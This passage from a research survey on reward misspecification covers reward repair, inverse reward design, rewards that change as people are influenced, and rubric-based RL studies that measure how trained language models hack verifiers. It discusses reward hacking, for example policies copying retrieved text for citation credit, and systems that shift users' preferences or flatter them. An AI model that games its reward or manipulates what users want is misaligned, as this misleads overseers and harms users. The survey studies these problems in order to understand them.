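Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, but with a harder tomato layout. Each round used 361 simulated preferences in traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 in glucose and 6,241 in the pandemic. The preference labels were noisy and based on return, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption.

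The method ultimately outperformed the base policy in all four environments. In a comparison with nine seeds per method, it significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round in every environment except traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the standard preference loss. No alternative significantly outperformed it after preference collection began.

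The penalties mattered in the tomato environment, where the base policy waters only three plants. Without them, the correction raised the reward for the squares that the base policy visits, and the robot went there instead of looking for other plants. An untrained base policy worked about as well as the usual one, but replacing the designer's proxy with a random neural network did not lead to near-optimal behaviour, so the method needs a proxy that contains some information about the task.

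### Two policies are not an open set

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' corollary on unhackability covers only the optimized policy and the base policy. A set of two policies contains no open set, so the corollary doesn't conflict with the near-triviality theorem.

In the four-action example, the corollary covers the policies "always b" and "always c", and both rewards rank b higher. They would still agree if we added every random mixture of b and c, because both returns rise with the probability of b. But a policy that picks b 90 percent of the time and d 10 percent has a repaired proxy return of 2.8 and a true return of 2.1. Switching from it to "always b" raises the proxy return to 3 and lowers the true return to 2, so the pair is hackable once we allow such policies.

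This can matter when someone reuses the repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on it for longer than they had during the repair. True return held up in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually deteriorated in the glucose environment.

If comparing the two policies would be too uninformative, a variant of the method considers all policies that could still be optimal and compares the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain. If returns are linear in known features, the variant's total shortfall over T rounds grows at most roughly like √T, so its average shortfall approaches zero. The researchers checked this growth rate in three random environments with six states each. They didn't use the variant in the four main environments because finding such pairs is intractable for complex learned rewards.

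### The designed reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, let the system itself allow for mistakes in the proxy. They treat the designer's reward R̃ as evidence about an unknown true reward R\*. Their assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(R̃ | R\*) ∝ exp( β · J\*(π_R̃) ).

Here J\*(π_R̃) is the true return, in that training environment, of the policy that R̃ produces. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule combines this probability with a prior over true rewards to give a posterior, the updated probability of each candidate.

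Suppose a designer tests the cleaning robot in a house without a kitchen and writes the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The kitchen's true reward k has no effect on any policy's return in that house, so it cancels out of the formula and the proxy provides no evidence about k. A robot that takes the proxy literally treats k as 0. A robot that uses inverse reward design keeps its prior for k, say an 80 percent chance that k is 1 and a 20 percent chance that it is −3 because cleaning the kitchen would damage something.

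The robot still needs a rule for acting on these probabilities. If it maximizes expected return, it can replace k with its mean, 0.2, and clean the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this works because return is linear in the reward. They instead use risk-averse planning, which prepares for the worst plausible reward, so the robot would leave the kitchen alone.

A single reward generally cannot express the worst case over a whole run, as with the worst-off rule for several references. In preliminary tests, the researchers got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step. This method gives each state one number, so it produces an ordinary reward, and the near-triviality theorem applies to it.

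"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world where the designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps also contained 5 percent lava. Robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that optimized the proxy literally. This improvement was harder to achieve when the proxy relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

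Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one.

### One unknown reward or several known ones

The definitions that use several reference rewards treat the candidate rewards in a posterior the same way as the rewards of different people. But only one of the candidates is the true reward, and more evidence can help identify it. If Anna and Ben want different things, there are still two rewards even when both are known perfectly.

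Suppose the robot has time for either the attic or the kitchen. In one house, a single resident values one of the rooms at 1 and the other at 0, but the robot doesn't know which. Either choice has an expected value of 0.5, and asking the resident raises this to 1. In another house, Anna values only the attic and Ben values only the kitchen. Either choice gives one of them 1 and the other 0, an average of 0.5, and asking them doesn't raise it.

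When an average reflects uncertainty, its weights are probabilities determined by the prior and the evidence, but when it combines several people's preferences, the weights are a choice that data about those preferences can't settle.

Confusing the two cases can produce false confidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as observations of one true reward. This assumption suits the designer in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), who knows the true reward implicitly. If Anna wrote some of the rewards and Ben the others, the same method would still treat them as observations of one reward. With more data, it could assign nearly all probability to a compromise that neither of them wants.

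### Would an informed judge have agreed all along?

A designer may edit a reward to fix a mistake or because people changed what they want, and the edit alone doesn't show which. Suppose a judge knows everything each policy does and ranks the policies by what people want at the time. If the judge would give the same ranking before and after the revision, the revision corrected the proxy; otherwise, the true reward changed.

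Suppose a designer changes the robot's reward from [1, 1, 0] to [1, 1, 1], so that it also counts the kitchen. If the designer had simply forgotten the kitchen, the old proxy was wrong from the start, because an informed judge would always have preferred a clean kitchen. But if the residents didn't care about the kitchen until they took up cooking, the old proxy was right at the time, and the judge's verdict would have changed along with their preferences.

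Iterated RLHF with a gold model, reward repair and inverse reward design all pass this test because they assume one fixed reference. With human labellers, developers could repeat some first-round comparisons in a later round, but changes beyond the usual noise would still be ambiguous. A labeller might now reject an answer after noticing a factual error, which corrects the data because they would have rejected it earlier with the same information. But if they knew all the relevant facts both times and now want something else, the reference has changed.

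The same question arises when developers remove a bias from a reward model. *One Bias After Another* finds that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models, and proposes a correction for the simpler biases. Removing a bonus for length corrects the proxy if readers always wanted short answers and long ones only impressed labellers, but it adapts the proxy to a changed true reward if readers used to want the extra detail and no longer do.

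## When the true reward itself is revised

Once the reference reward changes, anyone who claims that a policy hacks it has to specify which version they mean. How much this complicates the mathematics depends on what caused the change.

The true reward may change for reasons unrelated to the system, as when the residents take up cooking. If Rₜ is the reward at step t, a policy's return is the expected sum of γᵗRₜ(sₜ, aₜ). In a run of fixed length, this return is still linear in visit counts if we count the visits at each step separately. The theorems therefore still apply once the state includes the step number.

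Someone may also revise the true reward in response to what the policy does. A resident who sees the robot sweep dirt under the bed might add a rule against it. Each version is a fixed reward while it is in force, but the next version depends on earlier policies.

The policy may also change what people want, for example if the residents get used to an attic that the robot never cleans. The return is then no longer linear in the original visit counts.

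### Small revisions add up

Suppose the household revises its reward twice, from [1, 1, 0] to [1, 1, 1] and then to [0, 1, 1]. On the robot's eight plans, neither new reward forms a hackable pair with the one before it.

| Rooms cleaned | First version [1, 1, 0] | Second version [1, 1, 1] | Third version [0, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| attic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
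| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| attic, kitchen | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Yet the first and third versions of the reward are a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic instead of the kitchen raises the return under the first version from 0 to 1 and lowers the return under the third from 1 to 0. The two plans tie under the second version, so neither revision on its own reverses their order.

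Small revisions can add up to a complete reversal of the reward. These returns are whole numbers, so two plans that don't tie differ by at least 1, and a revision has to change the gap between them by at least 2 to reverse their order. Changing one room's reward by 1 changes the gap by at most 1, so it can make or break ties but can't reverse the order of two plans. Six such revisions turn [1, 1, 1] into [−1, −1, −1] by lowering the kitchen's reward to 0 and then to −1, then doing the same for the bedroom and the attic. None of the versions along the way is trivial. A household that compared each version only with the previous one would approve all six revisions and end up penalizing everything it used to reward.

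Comparing with the original version instead would flag the second of the six revisions, but it would do so even if the residents had sincerely changed their minds.

When all stochastic policies are allowed, comparing a revised reward with the previous version doesn't work as a filter either. By the near-triviality theorem, any revision from one non-trivial reward to another that changes the ordering of policies makes the two rewards a hackable pair, even if it only raises the kitchen's reward from 1 to 1.01.

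The size of the possible loss is more informative here. If a revision changes each room's reward by at most 0.01, a switch that raises the old return can lower the new return by at most 0.03. After 100 revisions in the same direction, the limit is 3, the value of the whole house under [1, 1, 1].

### A decision process with several versions of a person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to rewards that change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

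- a set of states S;
- a set Θ of reward parameters;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next parameter together;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ in Θ.

The parameter θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an action at the time, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. We can think of each θ as a version of the person. Any version can judge any step, including steps the person lived through as a different version. Each run lasts a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards are not discounted.

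In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist ("influenced") at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self. Natural Bob assigns a reward of 10 to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy content. Influenced Bob assigns −100 to doing nothing and 100 to conspiracy content. The table shows the total reward over three steps, with Bob starting out natural.

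| Who judges | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| natural Bob judges every step | 30 | −300 |
| influenced Bob judges every step | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

No policy is best for both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues call such a process *normatively ambiguous*.

If the current version judges each step, the answer also depends on the length of the run. Over H steps, always showing the content earns −100 once and 100 at every later step, or 100(H − 2) in total, while never showing it earns 10H. Influence therefore earns more in runs of three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for processes with two versions and a switch that nobody can undo. If the average reward after the switch can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy for a long enough run influences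 the person, because the loss from switching occurs only once and the gain recurs at every later step.

Adding up the rewards of different versions of Bob also assumes that those rewards share a scale. Multiplying natural Bob's rewards by ten doesn't change how he ranks policies, but never showing the content then earns a total of 100H, while always showing it earns 100H − 1,100. Influencing Bob therefore gives a lower total however long the run lasts.

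Carroll and colleagues give a second example to show why it is hard to rule out the conspiracy feed with a better formula. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energized she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are the same as Bob's, with only the names changed. Many people would reject the conspiracy feed and welcome the trainer, but a rule based only on the formal process must treat them alike. A fuller description could separate the two cases, but then someone has to decide which facts make an influence acceptable.

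Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single true reward, but their argument doesn't depend on that doubt. Bob might have one true reward, and the conspiracy content might merely mislead him. Influenced Bob's verdict would then be a mistake that an informed judge wouldn't make. But Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person then, so θ can include false beliefs and passing moods. No known method reliably separates these from what the person wants, so designers would still face several apparent rewards.

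### Initial, current, final or every version

Judging an assistant by the initial version of the true reward lets people bind their later selves. For example, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. An assistant that follows the initial version refuses the order. It also gains nothing merely by changing her mind.

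But this standard also locks in a bad starting point. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it influences him to become one again. Retraining on his new wishes may not help, because a person whose views have been locked in can repeat his old wishes.

Optimizing the initial version of the reward can even require changing the person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate it. A system that serves his current ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

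A variant judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This allows for ordinary growth but gives a tutor or therapist no credit for improving on that growth. Derek would have kept his ambition without the system, so this standard still favors pushing him into poetry.

Each moment can be judged by the current version of the true reward, since the person living through that moment seems well placed to judge it. Recommender systems trained on long-run clicks roughly follow this standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. As Bob's case shows, these systems can then get more clicks by changing what the user wants.

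Planning only one step ahead removes Bob's problem but leaves some incentives to influence people. Clickbait earns more reward now but disappoints users later, so a system that plans one step ahead shows it, while one that plans further ahead has a reason not to. Another fix allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the system. This rules out all influence, even influence that everyone would welcome.

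Behavior can be judged by the final version of the reward, since people often know more looking back. The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. But the system can itself produce the final version. Even in a run of one step, showing Bob the content earns 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots' flattery and hiding of information can be understood this way.

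A cautious designer could require every version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as having no system, then pick a policy that no other acceptable policy improves on. This resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' baseline, with a separate threshold for each version. It avoids comparing one version's gains with another's, but any version can veto a policy. Adding versions therefore makes it harder for a policy to be acceptable, whereas adding references makes the condition for Pareto-hackability harder to meet.

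Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy for each example. In the table, Bob starts out natural, and the clickbait user starts out trusting the recommendations.

| Standard | Conspiracy content | Poetry | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial version | doesn't show it | pushes Derek | shows it |
| version without the system | doesn't show it | pushes Derek | shows it |
| current version | shows it | leaves him alone | shows it only at the last step |
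| current version, one step ahead | doesn't show it | pushes Derek | shows it |
| current version, no influence allowed | doesn't show it | leaves him alone | doesn't show it |
| final version | shows it | pushes Derek until the last step | doesn't show it |
| every version | doesn't show it | leaves him alone | doesn't show it |

The two standards that avoid influence in all three examples also forbid the trainer from nudging Diana. An eighth standard treats one version of the person as authoritative, such as the energized Diana. It can give the right answer in both her case and Bob's, but only because someone has already decided which version to trust.

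Using the initial version of the reward protects promises, while using the current one lets people change their minds, so I don't expect one standard to suit every task. Requiring an action to do well under every version makes most sense where doing nothing is acceptable. It is a poor standard for a tutor, whose job is to influence people.

### Adding the version to the state

The standard mathematics applies again if the state includes θ. Visit counts then record how often the system takes each action under each version of the person. The counts and two possible rewards for Bob's three steps are as follows.

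| Bob's version and the action | Visits if it never shows the content | Visits if it always does | Reward by current version | Reward by natural version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural, do nothing | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| natural, show content | 0 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| influenced, do nothing | 0 | 0 | −100 | 10 |
| influenced, show content | 0 | 2 | 100 | −100 |

The returns are 30 and 100 under the current version, and 30 and −300 under the natural version. Return is linear in these counts, so the definition of hackable pairs and the near-triviality theorem apply to the larger state space.

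The larger state space doesn't determine which numbers go in the last two rows. Influenced Bob's verdict gives the current-version standard, and natural Bob's gives the initial-version standard. The two columns are a hackable pair, because moving from "never" to "always" raises one return and lowers the other.

The final-version standard doesn't fit in this table, because the reward for an early step depends on who Bob becomes later. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole runs can be written as an ordinary reward if the state records the entire history and the system receives the score at the end. So a fixed reward can express any of these standards, but only after someone has chosen which one to use.

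### Orderings, baselines and curves need a date

Suppose the residents' reward changes from [1, 1, 0] in January to [0, 1, 1] in June. The January robot cleans the attic and the bedroom, and the June robot cleans the bedroom and the kitchen.

| Policy | Return by January's reward | Return by June's reward |
|---|---|---|
| January robot | 2 | 1 |
| June robot | 1 | 2 |

A log that scores each robot when it is new shows 2 both times, as if nothing had happened. By January's reward the newer robot is worse, and by June's it is better. An ordering test therefore has to judge both policies by the reward of a single date. The change in the log splits into two parts:

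J_June(new) − J_Jan(old) = [J_June(new) − J_June(old)] + [J_June(old) − J_Jan(old)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the policy, here +1, and the second is the effect of changing the reward, here −1.

A designer who revises the true reward also has to recalculate the baseline. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are both [1, 1, 0], and the base policy cleans each room 70 percent of the time. The base policy's return is 1.4, and a robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom but skips the kitchen gets 2. If the true reward becomes [1, 1, 1], the robot still gets 2, but the base policy now gets 2.1. The proxy has become hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but a designer who kept the old threshold of 1.4 would miss this.

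If the policy influences people, the designer also has to say whose reward sets the threshold. Over three steps, showing Bob the content scores 330 points lower than doing nothing under natural Bob's reward, but 600 points higher under influenced Bob's.

Revising the reward can also change the shape of a gold curve even if the policies stay the same. Suppose a cleaning robot's saved policies move in equal steps from tossing a coin to decide whether to clean each room to cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. Under January's reward, their returns rise from 1 to 2. Under June's reward, every policy gets exactly 1, because gains in the bedroom cancel losses in the kitchen.

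*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured reward of real checkpoints can depend on the choice of judge. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for answering a prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks each answer against the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The reward rose sharply when the verifier scored the answers, but it rose much less and levelled off when three stronger models scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

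Among the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint, the share rejected by all three stronger models rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger verifier, the share was 15–21 percent in medicine and 19–28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

Changing the standard itself made an even larger difference. With the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without rubrics preferred the model from before training. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These comparisons are between different judges rather than different points in time, but a developer who replaced the gold judge partway through training would face the same problem.

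### Rubrics and judges rewritten during training

Several recent methods rewrite the rubric during training, often because the policy has found a way to exploit it. Rewriting the rubric can eliminate hacking by definition, even if the policy behaves the same way. If the household drops the kitchen from its standard, a robot that still skips the kitchen is no longer hacking. Showing that rewriting reduced hacking therefore requires a standard that the rewriting can't change.

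In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research reports. At each training step, another language model compares several reports on the same question and proposes new grading criteria. Some reward useful content that the existing criteria missed. Others penalize exploits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score. The method keeps the new criteria that best distinguish between the reports. An initial set of criteria, based on a web search, stays in use throughout training.

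Shao and colleagues evaluated the result on four outside benchmarks whose rubrics people had written or checked. Training without the new criteria lowered the average on three of them by up to 2 points. This supports the claim that rewriting produces better reports, but doesn't directly measure hacking. They also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean a higher benchmark score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also adds criteria during training but evaluates on a fixed set that contains none of them.

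Training reward is an especially poor guide to a policy's improvement when the criteria become stricter. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs its rubric writer to make the criteria stricter once rewards approach their maximum, so a policy can improve while its reward stays flat. *HarnessRL* (2026) isolates the effect of a revision by freezing the policy and regrading answers it has already given. The change in score measures the second bracket in the equation above, the effect of changing the reward. If the revision targets a spurious criterion, the score must fall. A fall confirms that the revision removes undeserved credit, provided the criterion really was spurious.

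*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hacking. Every five training steps, its system can rewrite the criteria, how it scores them and how it combines the scores. It tests each candidate revision on the same recorded answers and keeps the old version if none is better. For the final comparison, the researchers listed types of hacking in advance, hid the list from the system that rewrites the reward, and checked all outputs without knowing which method had produced them. Lower scores in this comparison mean less hacking.

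| Training reward | Hacking in writing | Hacking in roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 7.7 | 6.06 |
| fixed rubrics, two methods | 13.8 and 14.7 | 7.43 and 8.52 |
| rewritten criteria, two methods | 11.0 and 10.1 | 9.58 and 8.83 |
| whole reward system rewritten | 6.5 | 5.25 |

On the writing task, rewriting only the criteria reduced hacking compared with fixed rubrics, but not below the base model's level. On roleplay, it did worse than fixed rubrics. Only the full method improved on the base model in both tasks, and three outside language models rated its outputs highest on average.

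The list of hacks and the outside judges serve as the true reward here. They make the comparison fair, but a list written in advance leaves out any kind of hack that nobody thought of.

In another test, the researchers used the final reward system from the start of training and kept it fixed. The roleplay score was 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the system evolved and 60.9 for the base model. This suggests that many of the revisions were repairs for what the policy was doing at the time. If they had simply brought the reward closer to one correct standard, we might expect the final version to do at least as well when used from the start. A good training signal for one stage can be a poor one for another, even while the standard for judging the result stays the same.

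Other methods reduce exploitation without rewriting the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria so that the policy can't rely on any single one, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training.

At the other extreme, *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy together without outside supervision, but reports its gains on separate benchmarks. Such benchmarks matter because a policy and its judge can adapt to each other's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two may settle into a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

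An outside check can also lose its value if developers keep tuning the judge to it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 directories of code, but the same judge agreed with the labels 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.
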